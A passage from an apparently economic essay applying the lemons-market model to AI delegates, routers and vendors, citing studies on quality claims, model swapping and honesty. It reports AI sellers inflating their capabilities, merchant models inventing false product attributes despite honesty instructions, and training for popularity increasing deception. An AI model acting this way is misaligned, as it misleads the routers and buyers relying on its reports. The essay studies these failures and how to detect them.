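The same method could separate deliberate inflation from sincere error. A researcher would ask a delegate for a neutral estimate of its quality, and then ask it to write a listing that competes for work. Any increase from the estimate to the listing would be deliberate, and any inflation already in the estimate would be sincere error. In the Toolflation market, asking the Gemini sellers a neutral question beforehand could have shown whether they knew that their unsupported claims were false.

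### Claims that a vendor writes

When the vendor writes the claim, the relevant knowledge is the vendor's. A vendor that has tested its delegate thoroughly is like Akerlof's car owner, who knows the car's quality better than a buyer does. A vendor that has never tested its delegate knows much less, but it still knows which model it used and how many customers have complained.

Vendors can also mislead with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave both models the same tests and ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 first on its two main indices. OpenAI's own charts showed its model, Astra, ahead on almost everything else. Both sets of results can be right, because each model is better at some things. But a router that relied on only one vendor's page would get a one-sided comparison,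 even if every number was correct.

### What each case means for the market

A delegate or vendor that knows its quality and overstates it satisfies Akerlof's first premise. A penalty can deter the overstatement if somebody can detect it.

Sincere error can send work to the wrong delegate even when no vendor lies, but the mechanism isn't Akerlof's, because a sincerely mistaken vendor would decide whether to stay in the market based on its mistaken belief. Suppose the vendors in pools A and B believe their own claims, and each leaves if the price falls below what it thinks its delegate is worth. As the price falls, pool A loses its strong delegate first, as in Akerlof's market, even though every vendor is overconfident. Pool B loses its weak delegate first, because that delegate's vendor thinks it is worth the most, so the average quality on offer rises. Akerlof's result can therefore hold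 when vendors are overconfident, but not when their beliefs rank the delegates in the wrong order.

Penalties for lying don't prevent sincere errors, because the delegate believes what it reports. Penalties for failure can even select the wrong delegates. If a contract pays $1 for success and charges $1 for failure, a well-calibrated delegate with a 45% chance of success declines it. A delegate that estimates its chance at 70% when the true chance is 30% accepts, expecting to gain 40 cents per task, but loses 40 cents on average. The penalty therefore leaves only the worse delegate, at least until that delegate runs out of money or learns from its losses.

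If a penalty covers only deliberate lies, a vendor is safer not testing its delegate, since it can't knowingly misstate a figure it never measured. A penalty for any published figure that proves too high, even if the vendor believed it, gives the vendor a reason to test before publishing.

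## Three ways a good delegate can be driven out

A vendor that has tested its delegate and found it good can still do badly in a market where routers can't see quality. Mittal uses "driven out" both for vendors that stop making an effort and for vendors that leave. This section treats these separately and adds a third case, in which a good delegate simply loses work.

- Displacement means that routers give a delegate fewer tasks than they would if they knew everyone's true quality. The delegate is still on offer and is as good as before.
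- Disinvestment means that a vendor stops paying for quality because higher quality earns it nothing extra. The delegate gets worse, but it stays on offer and may get as many tasks as ever.
- Exit means that a vendor withdraws a delegate because the market pays less than its reservation value. Routers would still have given it work, but the vendor no longer wants it at that price.

Displacement, disinvestment and exit can each happen without the others. Prakash's simulation showed displacement alone. The credulous router gave the best delegate none of its 100 tasks, yet that delegate stayed in the pool with its quality unchanged. Disinvestment would happen alone if every vendor of contract summarisers swapped its large model for a small one at the same time without changing its listing. The routers would not detect the change, so every vendor would keep its share of the work while the summaries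 got worse. Exit would happen alone if a router picked at random and paid everyone the same, and the vendor of the best delegate got its full share of tasks but withdrew because it lost money on each one.

Of the three, only exit is Akerlof's mechanism. His car owners can't change the quality of their cars, and any of them could sell at the going price. Disinvestment is a form of moral hazard, and displacement doesn't require a price.

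Displacement can still lead to exit if a vendor has fixed costs. A vendor that spends $300 a month on testing and maintenance spends 10 cents per task at 3,000 tasks a month, but 30 cents at 1,000. The best Amazon tool in the Toolflation market lost about two thirds of its work in one set of runs, which would triple any fixed cost per task.

### Three delegates at one price

Suppose three delegates answer correctly 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and a correct answer is worth one dollar. Routers know the average quality on offer but can't tell the delegates apart or check the answers, so they pay every delegate what an average answer is worth. With all three in the market, that is 70 cents per task.

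Suppose a task costs the vendors of the 90%, 70% and 50% delegates 72, 62 and 30 cents. At a price of 70 cents, the 90% delegate leaves because its vendor loses 2 cents on each task. The other two average 60%, so the price falls to 60 cents. The 70% delegate then leaves too, because its vendor's cost is 62 cents. Only the 50% delegate remains, at a price of 50 cents. An informed router would have paid 80 cents for the 90% delegate, which would have left both the router and the vendor better off.

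Different costs give very different results:

| Cost per task of the 90%, 70% and 50% delegates | Who leaves at 70 cents | New price | Who leaves next | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72, 62 and 30 cents | 90% delegate | 60 cents | 70% delegate | 50% delegate |
| 72, 50 and 30 cents | 90% delegate | 60 cents | Nobody | 70% and 50% delegates |
| 10, 62 and 30 cents | Nobody | 70 cents | Nobody | All three |
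| 30, 62 and 72 cents | 50% delegate | 80 cents | Nobody | 90% and 70% delegates |

In the bottom row, the worst delegate is the most expensive to run, so the same hidden quality and single price improve the market. Akerlof's result holds only if the reservation value rises with quality, and steeply enough that the best delegate's reservation value exceeds the value of an average answer. With costs of 40, 35 and 30 cents, the better delegates cost more to run, but none of them leaves.

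Mittal's Proposition 1.2 is the two-type version of this example. Each type of provider has an outside option, meaning what it gets by staying out of the market, and the good type's is worth at least as much as the bad type's. If the payment for average reliability covers the good type's outside option, everyone can stay. If it doesn't, the good type leaves, routers treat everyone left as bad, and the market survives only if the bad type accepts the lower payment. This takes one step with two types, but with many levels of quality the market can unravel in rounds, which Zhang and colleagues model as an upper limit on quality that falls until the average settles.

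If providers are split evenly between Mittal's reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.55, and a correct answer is again worth a dollar, the price is 73.5 cents. Good providers leave if their reservation value is higher than that. If it is 80 cents, they stay only if more than two thirds of providers are good.

Under the proposition, full participation can last if the price is high enough, but a market won't necessarily reach it. Suppose good providers will accept no less than 70 cents. When they are all in the market, the price is 73.5 cents, so they stay. But if they have all left, the price is 55 cents, and no single provider can raise it by coming back. The market could therefore stay bad even after whatever drove them out has gone.

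### Do better delegates cost more to run?

Mittal assumes that good providers have the better outside option, but gives no evidence. Whether they do depends partly on running costs. A vendor that rents its model pays for each token (a short piece of text that the model reads or writes), so the model's price is the vendor's running cost.

Within one family of models, better ones cost more. *Mind the Delay* (2026) lists three sizes of the Qwen3 model at $0.17, $0.29 and $0.64 per million output tokens, with average scores of 35%, 79% and 90% on four kinds of task. But reading a 10,000-token contract and writing a 1,000-token summary would cost only about 0.35 cents with the largest model and 0.06 cents with the smallest. If the going price for a summary is 70 cents, that difference won't make anybody leave.

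Long tasks are different, because an agent may call its model dozens of times. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, ran seven models as agents that answer questions from files, databases, documents and the web. The scores below are averages over their five benchmarks.

| Model | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | $8.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | $0.60 |
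| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62% | $1.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | $0.10 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 15% | $0.06 |

The three strong models all cost more than the four weak ones, as Akerlof's mechanism requires. Among the strong models, however, a higher cost doesn't always come with a higher score. Astra costs 14 times as much as Opus and scores one point higher, while Sonnet costs more than twice as much as Opus and scores lower.

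Whether costs like these would drive models out depends on what a correct answer is worth. Suppose it is worth $1, each model's score is its chance of answering correctly, and routers pay all seven models the average value of their answers. The price then starts at 40 cents. Opus leaves because its answers cost 60 cents each, even though they are worth 69. Astra and Sonnet leave too, but their answers cost more than they are worth, so an informed router wouldn't hire them either. The four weak models that remain average only 20%, so the price falls to 20 cents and two more leave. The last two, GPT-5.4 and GLM, have an average score below 20%.

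If a correct answer is worth $15, the price starts at about $6 and only Astra leaves. The price then falls to about $5.30, which easily covers everyone else's costs, so routers can still use Opus, which is nearly as good as Astra. Akerlof's kind of exit is therefore a danger mainly where running a delegate costs a large part of what its answer is worth.

Listed prices are a poor guide to these costs. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total, mainly because it wrote more hidden reasoning before answering. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a later version found this in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons. Sonnet is an example from the table above, since its listed price is half that of Opus. Using more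 tokens doesn't mean better work, either. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents had lower success rates on the coding problems where they used more tokens, probably because those problems were harder.

The link between price and quality is weakest among companies that host the same model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured competing hosts of six open models. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but the typical correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05. The cheapest host was more than five percentage points less accurate than the best host in 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, and the most expensive host trailed the best by that much in 3 of the 18.

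A host's price can also be well above its cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) estimates that the margin of the most cost-competitive provider ranges from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required. A company that runs its own model may therefore accept much less than it now charges, which makes exit less likely than one would infer from list prices.

Falling token prices don't necessarily make a task cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The economist Torsten Slok attributes the increased spending to companies running more agents. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, a task costs the same as before.

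### Better uses elsewhere

A reservation value also includes the value of whatever else the vendor could do with the delegate. If the vendor can serve a registry's routers and its own customers at the same time, it loses no other business by listing the delegate, and the reservation value is just the running cost.

That changes if computing capacity is scarce. Suppose the 90% delegate costs only 10 cents to run, but its vendor is short of chips and has regular customers who know how good it is and pay 85 cents. For every task the delegate does for a router at 70 cents, the vendor has to turn away one of those customers. The delegate's reservation value is therefore 85 cents, so it leaves the registry. Customers who can recognise quality will pay more for a better delegate, so this outside option rises with quality. The baseball cards followed a similar pattern, since owners of good ones mostly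 sold them with a professional grade.

Akerlof's premise could plausibly hold in this way for delegates that are cheap to run. I found no evidence on how often vendors face such a choice or how much they would earn elsewhere.

### Paying for quality that nobody can see

Disinvestment needs much weaker conditions. In Mittal's Corollary 1.1, each provider first decides whether to pay some amount to become reliable, and it is unreliable if it doesn't pay. Its income then depends only on how reliable routers rate it. As in Mittal's theorem on listings, routers rate every provider at the average reliability, and one provider is too small a part of the market to move that average. Its income is therefore the same whether or not it pays, so it loses money by paying.

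Nobody pays for quality, so every delegate ends up unreliable. This happens however little quality costs, whereas a good delegate exits only if its reservation value is above the going price. In the three-delegate example, a good delegate that costs 10 cents to run would stay in the market, but its vendor would still gain by running a worse one for 5 cents.

Sourati and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 working alone scored 21% at 34 cents per task. When they added a planner, a set of specialist agents and a verifier, it scored 58% at $1.57. On these figures, a vendor that paid for the additions but earned no more for them could save $1.23 per task by switching them off.

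A vendor that can cut quality may stay in the market instead of leaving. In the three-delegate example with costs of 72, 62 and 30 cents, suppose all the vendors can use the 30-cent model. At a price of 70 cents, the vendor of the 90% delegate would earn 40 cents per task by switching, instead of losing 2 cents, and the vendor of the 70% delegate would earn 40 cents instead of 8. After both switch, the price falls to 50 cents and all three vendors make 20 cents per task. Routers get the same 50% quality as they did after the exits, but every listing is still there. With these numbers the switch isn't wasteful, because the cheap model produces 20 cents of value above its cost and the best one only 18, but it would be very wasteful if the best model cost 40 cents.

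The corollary assumes that providers earn money only through what routers believe. A vendor has a reason to invest if it has to refund failed tasks, if its customers come back after good work, or if it uses the delegate itself. The corollary also assumes that each provider is tiny. If routers can track the pool's average and one of three vendors raises its reliability from 0.55 to 0.92, everyone's price rises by 12 cents, and that vendor might find the improvement worth paying for. In a pool of a hundred vendors, the same improvement would raise the price by 0.4 cents.

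Mittal also simulated the investment decision, starting with half the providers reliable. In each round, providers choose whether to pay for reliability and what to advertise, based on what earns them the most at the time. Within a few rounds, almost none pay for reliability, and the reliability that routers get falls to 0.55 (results averaged over 24 runs).

The simulation illustrates the corollary but doesn't test it. Mittal assumed the two reliabilities and the starting share, and used no language model. Quality earns these providers nothing and they always choose the most profitable option, so they were bound to stop paying for it. Mittal says the magnitudes are not evidence about real systems.

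### No tasks, no record

A router that learns from results could in principle bring back a good delegate that was driven out, but it learns only about the delegates it uses. A delegate that gets no tasks builds up no record, so it may keep getting no tasks.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives a classic example, in which a chooser tries two options once each and from then on always picks the one with the better record. If the better option fails its trial and the worse one succeeds, the chooser never tries the better one again, because its success rate stays at zero while the worse option's can fall but never reach zero. With delegates that are right 90% and 50% of the time, this happens in 5% of cases (0.1 × 0.5), and with delegates at 70% and 50%, in 15%. Similar failures can occur with substantial probability even after many initial trials of each option.

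A sceptical router can miss a better delegate even without bad luck. Suppose it ignores claims and assumes that every newcomer is average, at 0.70. If its current delegate has a proven record of 0.80, it has no immediate reason to try anyone else, so it never discovers a newcomer whose true quality is 0.90. If the router half believes claims, a newcomer that underrates itself at 0.75 still won't get a trial, while one that claims 0.95 probably will. Inflating its claim can therefore get a delegate its first chance to build a record.

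*FlyRoute* (Li, Zhou and Wu, 2026) shows this effect in a system, built from real company traffic, that routes developers' questions to four specialist agents. Always choosing the agent with the best-known profile "starves" the others of evidence. After 500 questions, a router that never explored sent 81.1% of test questions to the right specialist, compared with 84.1% for one that deliberately tried agents it knew little about. After all 7,211 questions, the gap had shrunk to 88.5% against 89.8%, so the lack of exploration slowed the router's improvement but didn't stop it. The four agents covered different subjects, though, so each would have got some work anyway, whereas some of ten agents competing to summarise contracts might get none.

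Language models may be poor at exploring. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents had to find the best of many candidates using a limited number of noisy measurements. Claude Opus 4.7 spent between 75% and 86% of its measurements on candidates it had already tested. Across the models and instructions tested, failure to explore accounted for at least 89% of the shortfall from the best possible result. This is only a hint about how such models would behave as routers, because the task didn't involve delegation.

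A marketplace's design can put new agents at a disadvantage, even good ones. Under the reputation system proposed in *Anduin* (2026), a router sees no rating for a new provider until another router with a similar history has used that provider. Chiu and colleagues likewise expect adverse selection to leave new agents with fewer opportunities to gain real-world experience.

There is experimental evidence that human freelancers face the same obstacle. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 workers at random in an online marketplace and published evaluations of their work. They were drawn from 3,767 applicants for ten-hour data-entry jobs at $3 an hour or less (Pallais 2016, trial registry entry). Being hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and a more detailed evaluation helped further. Pallais argues that employers try too few newcomers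 because the employer pays for the trial while the worker benefits from the public record. Low-paid workers can't easily compensate an employer for the risk. A vendor whose delegate costs a few cents per task could offer free trials, although the router would still have to check the answers.

### Have good agents left real markets?

A short search found no documented case of a capable agent, tool or vendor leaving a market because routers couldn't recognise its quality. Such cases may exist, but for now it is only a prediction that good delegates will leave.

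A registry full of inactive agents and fake reviews doesn't show that good agents left, though a market might look like that after they had. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, an open registry of agents on three blockchains. More than 170,000 agents registered between January and May 2026, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a live address. Most of the entries were placeholders that had never become working agents. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers appeared to be fake accounts acting together. Good vendors may have stayed away, but a list of those who registered can't show that.

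He and colleagues come closer, because they measured the same hosts three times over 43 days. The cheapest host of adequate quality changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases in the first 13 days and in 2 of 18 over the following month. The reasons included hosts leaving the market and quality falling without notice, which resemble exit and disinvestment. However, a host can leave for lack of customers, and quality can fall because of a faulty update.

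Laboratory work can't fill this gap. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a lemons market in which people given different amounts of information choose among good and bad AI systems, so it tests whether users adopt the systems but not whether vendors would withdraw them.

A field test would have to measure quality before anyone left the market. Tang and colleagues have already measured it for their 20 Apify tools. Somebody could go back in a year, see which tools are still on sale and run them again. If the best ones had disappeared more often than the rest, the researchers could ask their vendors whether price was the reason.

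## Delegates that can be retrained, copied or swapped

Anyone who reran the Apify tools a year later might be testing different models under the same names and descriptions. Akerlof's fourth premise is that quality is fixed before the sale, so a used car's owner decides only whether to sell. A vendor of AI delegates can also improve its delegate, change how honestly the delegate describes itself, run a thousand copies of it, or put another model behind the same listing.

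Different parties control these operations, and some are easier for a router to notice than others.

| Operation | Who can do it | What a router sees |
|---|---|---|
| Raising ability | The model's developer, by training; the vendor, by adding tools, instructions or checks | Nothing until the results improve |
| Changing how honestly it reports | The developer, by training; the vendor, by changing the instructions | A different listing |
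| Copying | Anyone who holds or rents the model and has enough computing power | The same delegate taking more jobs |
| Replacing the model | The vendor, the company that hosts the model, or a routing service in between | Nothing |

A vendor that rents its model from a developer controls the delegate's instructions but has little say in how the developer trains it. Both companies can therefore be responsible for an inflated claim.

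### One owner for the router and the delegates

Suppose a law firm runs its own planner and its own three contract summarisers. If one summariser reports 95% accuracy but gets only 70% of its summaries right, no vendor profits from the inflated figure, and the firm bears the consequences of the mistakes. The inflated figure is an engineering fault, which the firm can correct by testing the summariser on contracts its lawyers have already reviewed and giving the planner the measured accuracy. It can also retrain the summariser to estimate its accuracy better. Good summarisers can't leave, because the firm decides which ones to run, but the planner can keep sending work to the wrong summariser until someone runs the test.

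The owner's customers have less protection. An AI company that routes subscribers' questions among its own models has good reason to measure those models properly, but its interests may differ from its subscribers'. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) considers a company that pays for each answer and subscribers who give up on slow ones. In some cases the company gains by deliberately slowing its answers, which saves it money but leaves subscribers worse off.

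### Asking for honesty

When outside vendors run the delegates, the vendors decide whether to correct a false claim that may be winning them work. The correction can be very easy, as Tang and colleagues found when adding one sentence made the Gemini sellers' inflation mild. The table gives averages for rounds five to nine of those Amazon reruns, with Claude Code as the buyer.

| Instruction to the Gemini sellers | Buyers' success | Unsupported claims per description | Choices of the first tool listed |
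|---|---|---|---|
| Get selected more often | 41% | 3.9 | 50% |
| The same, plus the sentence on accuracy | 94% | 0.8 | 11% |
| Revenue depends on selection | 30% | 5.4 | 68% |

With the extra sentence, buyers did better than the 87% they had managed with the vendors' original descriptions. The two altered versions appear to rest on one run each, but the differences are far larger than the usual variation between runs. Adding the sentence required no retraining, but the vendor writes the instructions and, as Tang and colleagues point out, may well leave such a sentence out.

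The sentence might also fail when competition is fiercer. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four older models write listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and was instructed to win the sale or to match a rival. Even when the instructions also demanded honesty, 63% to 80% of the attributes that merchants added were false. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of this demand, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about lost reputation helped much, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with that warning, 48% and 43% of the attributes these two models added were false when they were told to win.

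The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Tang's sellers had a mild objective and a real output record to consult, while Yang's merchants were under explicit pressure and had only partial information about their products. The models also came from different generations.

Yang and colleagues had more success reducing false claims when lying made the merchants lose sales. A falling reputation did almost nothing by itself, but false claims dropped sharply when a merchant also received a note after each fall and kept it in memory. The note suggested that the merchant reconsider whatever might have caused the loss, without mentioning honesty. The share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

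### Training for honesty

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a lemon market in which twelve AI sellers offer used cars to twelve AI buyers. One deceptive operator controls some of the sellers, advertises poor cars as good ones, and replaces any seller identity whose ratings fall too low. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000. In each of 50 rounds, a buyer sees up to five listings with prices and seller ratings, and can buy at most one car.

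The deceptive sellers took less than 5% of revenue when they were three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when they were nine. Buyers protected themselves largely by buying less. Their bids fell from about ten per round to six, so honest sellers lost business too, much as Akerlof described.

Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. They rewarded it for spotting deceptive sellers, getting good value and keeping the market healthy, and they added more deceptive sellers as it improved. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%. That gain is small, since the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training, but the number of deceptive sellers roughly doubled over the same period. The buyer stayed cautious even with honest sellers, buying from them only 17% to 33% of the time.

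This trains routers to be sceptical. Karten and colleagues designed the deceptive sellers to deceive and didn't try to make them honest. In a separate market, where five firms tend to undercut one another until they go bankrupt, they trained a seller that learned to keep its price above cost, and the overall survival rate of firms rose from 21% to 87%. So training can change how a seller competes, at least when its reward depends on the health of the market.

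A vendor is more likely to reward sales. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effect of doing so. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronic products, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the customers would say about the pitches. They ran similar experiments with election statements and social media posts, and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or harmful content.

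Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, though in sales it stayed rare. Qwen misrepresented the product in 0.91% of its pitches before training and in 1.43% or 1.27% afterwards, depending on the method. Llama went from 2.28% to 2.41% or 2.60%. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, training added about five misleading pitches for Qwen and at most three or four for Llama. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama, and Qwen's sales hardly improved.

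The evidence from politics and social media is stronger. Disinformation in Qwen's election statements rose from 5.7% to about 7%, and in its social media posts from 1.7% to 4.8% with the second method. Llama's social media posts were the exception, as disinformation in them fell.

El and Zou's result is therefore good evidence that training for popularity can make a model less truthful, but weak evidence about product listings in particular. One would expect this effect from the reward, because customers in the experiment couldn't check whether a protective smartwatch case was made of silicone. A pitch that made up that detail could win, and the model was trained on the winning pitch.

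### Paying for ability

Retraining can also make a delegate better at its work. In the last section, vendors stopped paying for quality because higher quality earned them nothing extra. Chiu and colleagues used AI-Work, their simulated job market, to test whether a different form of payment changes this.

In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains. One round of training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill and the maximum of 1, so an agent with a skill of 0.50 reaches 0.55 after one round and about 0.83 after ten. Under flat pay, the platform pays the winner of a job its full bid, however well it does the work. Under performance pay, the platform pays the bid multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1.

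Agents trained more under performance pay, and the difference grew over time. Chiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other scoring, reputation and learning rules. Clients were better off under performance pay every time, and their average utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66. The effect on training was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked, so extra training probably doesn't explain all of the clients' gain.

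Price competition had the opposite effect. When the platform published the winning bids, agents undercut one another and trained less, and the average winning bid fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget. Low bids also seemed to help agents more than skill did in a flat-pay contest among eight language models. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, while training in only 2.9% of rounds and winning jobs at 55% of the budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and ended with 10.9% of the market.

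"Training" here means adding to a number that represents skill, which is much simpler than retraining a model. Performance pay also depends on the platform scoring each job correctly. Under that scheme, the platform would have paid the contract summariser in full, because nobody noticed that the summary was wrong.

### One good delegate, many copies

A vendor can run the same delegate for every router that wants it, so one test of the delegate's quality can help all of them. A used car can be sold to only one buyer at a time, so evidence that it is good helps only that buyer. A convincing test that costs $1,000 would be too expensive for most used cars, but for a delegate that does 100,000 tasks it comes to a cent per task.

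Copying can therefore stop a market from unravelling. Suppose the three delegates from the last section, which are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, cost 40, 35 and 30 cents per task to run, and a correct answer is again worth a dollar. Routers have good evidence about the 90% delegate but can't tell the other two apart.

Together, the other two delegates can at best offer answers worth 60 cents on average for 35 cents each, which leaves the router 25 cents better off per answer. The 90% delegate beats this offer at any price below 65 cents, and its vendor can run enough copies to do all the work. Nobody needs to know anything more about the other two, and the best delegate has no reason to leave.

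The same example shows how the 90% delegate could come to dominate. If routers could also identify the 70% delegate, that delegate could offer them a gain of 35 cents, and the 90% delegate would have to charge less than 55 cents. Hidden quality drove out the best car in Akerlof's model, but here it lets the best delegate charge up to 10 cents more, because routers can't identify the 70% delegate.

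It also protects the leader from newcomers. Suppose a delegate that is right 95% of the time enters, also at a cost of 40 cents. Routers would value it at the average of the three unproven delegates, about 72 cents, which leaves a gain of at most 32 cents. The leader could keep all the work by cutting its price to 58 cents. The newcomer would have to pay for its own convincing test to win any tasks.

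Chiu and colleagues found a similar tendency in AI-Work. When they let agents take more jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share. Jobs were spread more evenly when there were more types of work. In a market of 100 agents, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. This measure of inequality is 0 if all agents get equal shares and close to 1 if one agent gets everything. Reputation in AI-Work is specific to each type of job, so variety lets agents build separate niches.

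These agents chose their actions at random, so the concentration came from the platform's rules, not from strategy. The two Gini figures measure the effect of job variety, not of copying. In the experiment with eight language models, each agent could take at most three jobs per round, which prevented any one agent from taking all the work.

Routers may be better off with one dominant good delegate than with a market full of bad ones, but dominance has a drawback besides the higher price. If one delegate summarises nearly everyone's contracts, any clause it misreads will be misread for nearly everyone. Copies of a delegate can also differ. He and colleagues found that accuracy differed between hosts of the same model, so evidence about one host's copy may not apply to another's.

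### The same listing, a different model

A vendor whose delegate has a good record can save money by switching to a cheaper model under the same listing. This is moral hazard, because the vendor makes a hidden choice after the router has picked the delegate.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe several ways a company that sells access to a model can swap it for another. The company can run a compressed version, send only some requests to a cheaper model, or switch to the real model whenever it recognises a test. Customers see only the returned text, so they have little evidence of which model produced it.

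Partial swaps, in which a vendor substitutes another model for only some requests, are especially hard to notice because no single response reveals them. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that sends 200 requests and looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. In 13 of 16 set-ups, it detected a swap affecting 10% of requests at least 69% of the time. The false alarm rate was below 7% for each of the 26 honest services tested. Each test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

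That test takes few enough resources for a router to repeat it often, but the tester scores the answers on its own hardware, which presumably requires a copy of the advertised model. Both models in the experiment were open. A2A doesn't require an agent card to name a model, and a router can't check for a substitute unless the original is identified.

A routing service can also make the swap. These services now sit between many customers and models, and one of the largest, OpenRouter, reports more than 500 models and 10 million users. *VeriRouter* (2026) points out that such a service could pick a model the customer had ruled out, rewrite the request or alter the answer. A customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the service or the model is at fault.

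#### Paying enough for the better model

If routers can measure the quality of each answer, they can pay vendors enough that they choose to use the better model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, calculate how much this takes. In their setup, the vendor receives a fixed share of the value of its work and secretly chooses which model to run and how many tokens to use. Extra tokens improve the answer by less and less, up to a ceiling that depends on the model.

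Let *s* be the vendor's share, *M* the model's ceiling, and *t* the share below which the model isn't worth running at all. If the vendor spends the best number of tokens, its profit from that model is:

profit = *M* × (*s* − *t* − *t* × ln(*s*/*t*))

Suppose a cheap model has an accuracy ceiling of 60% and is worth running when the vendor's share is above 5%, while a better model has a ceiling of 90% and is worth running above 10%. The vendor makes more from the cheap model until its share reaches about 42%. It then switches to the better model, and accuracy jumps from about 53% to 68%.

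The router also gains from paying that much. It keeps 58% of the value of the better work, or about 40 points. With the cheap model it can keep at most 36 points, by paying the vendor 22%. But generous pay doesn't always get the vendor to run the better model. If that model were worth running only above a share of 20%, the vendor would use the cheap one even if it kept the full value of the work.

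Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to six pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning programs playing the router and the vendor settled close to the predicted shares.

#### Making vendors compete

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, use competition to limit swapping. A user has a long series of queries and several providers to choose from. Each provider advertises a model and a price per token, but it can secretly run a cheaper model or pad its answers to increase the bill. The user can judge what each answer was worth. Before the first query, the user announces a procedure with four phases:

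1. Every provider gets a test batch of queries. With a million queries in total, as in the simulation, each batch has about 4,000.
2. The provider that offers the best value, after subtracting its bills, gets most of the remaining queries. The user tells it what value the runner-up delivered, and it keeps the work unless its own average falls clearly below that level.
3. If the winner has kept to that level, it gets another batch that the user doesn't check. The losers also get an unchecked batch each.
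4. Every provider gets a final unchecked batch, which is larger if its answers in the test were more valuable and shorter.

In the unchecked phases, the user expects each provider to run its cheapest model and bill for the longest possible answer. That profit is the provider's reward for behaving well earlier. The batch sizes are set so that honesty in the test is close to a provider's best strategy, whatever the other providers do.

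Competition among providers leaves the user with roughly the value that an honest runner-up would have delivered. If an honest answer is worth 50 cents after payment from the best provider and 35 from the runner-up, the user gets about 35 cents per query. The best provider can keep the other 15 by swapping models or padding its bills. Cao and colleagues prove that no procedure of this kind can guarantee the user any fixed fraction of those 15 cents in the long run.

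The simulation used real prices and stored answers from models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The best provider handled about 874,000 of the million queries. It earned most by being honest in the test and then delivering only second-best value. The user got about 611,000 points of value from it, compared with 808,000 if it had stayed honest.

The guarantee is only as good as the second-best provider, so it is weakest where copying has let one delegate become much better than the rest. It also fails if the two best providers collude or if the user can't recognise a bad answer. The proof assumes that a provider's more expensive models give users better value, but Sourati's figures in the last section included an expensive model that scored lower than a cheaper one.

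### Human sellers do this too

An economist might object that none of this is special to AI. Freelancers take courses, firms copy their rivals' methods, and a law firm can use a senior partner to win a client and then hand the work to a trainee. Economic theory already covers such behaviour. Chiu and colleagues base their training rule on the 1960s theory of human capital, and Sreenivas and Larson extend a standard model of hidden effort. Mittal's result on disinvestment comes from a lemons model in which sellers choose their quality.

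The objection is correct that fixed quality was a simplifying assumption in one famous example, and that economists can drop it without a new theory. But the size of these effects depends on how quickly and cheaply a seller can change its quality, and delegates differ greatly from people in both respects.

A vendor can switch models between one request and the next, and switch back when it suspects a test, whereas a law firm's client would notice a different name or voice if a trainee replaced the partner for one question in ten. Agents can also be improved quickly. Karten and colleagues trained their price-setting seller in about a day on a single high-end chip, and Tang and colleagues changed the honesty of ten sellers by adding a sentence.

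The difference in cost is greatest for copying. A firm that wants a second expert has to hire or train another person, whose ability may differ from the first's. A firm that wants a second copy of a delegate pays only for the computing power to run it. Reputations help the best human freelancers too, but a freelancer doesn't have enough hours to take over a market.

Vendors also have more control over delegates than employers have over staff, but that control isn't complete. An employee can refuse to mislead a client, or resign and take the skill to a competitor. A delegate can't resign, though some models do hold back, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Tang's reruns. A vendor that wanted a less scrupulous seller could have used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is much easier than replacing a sales team.

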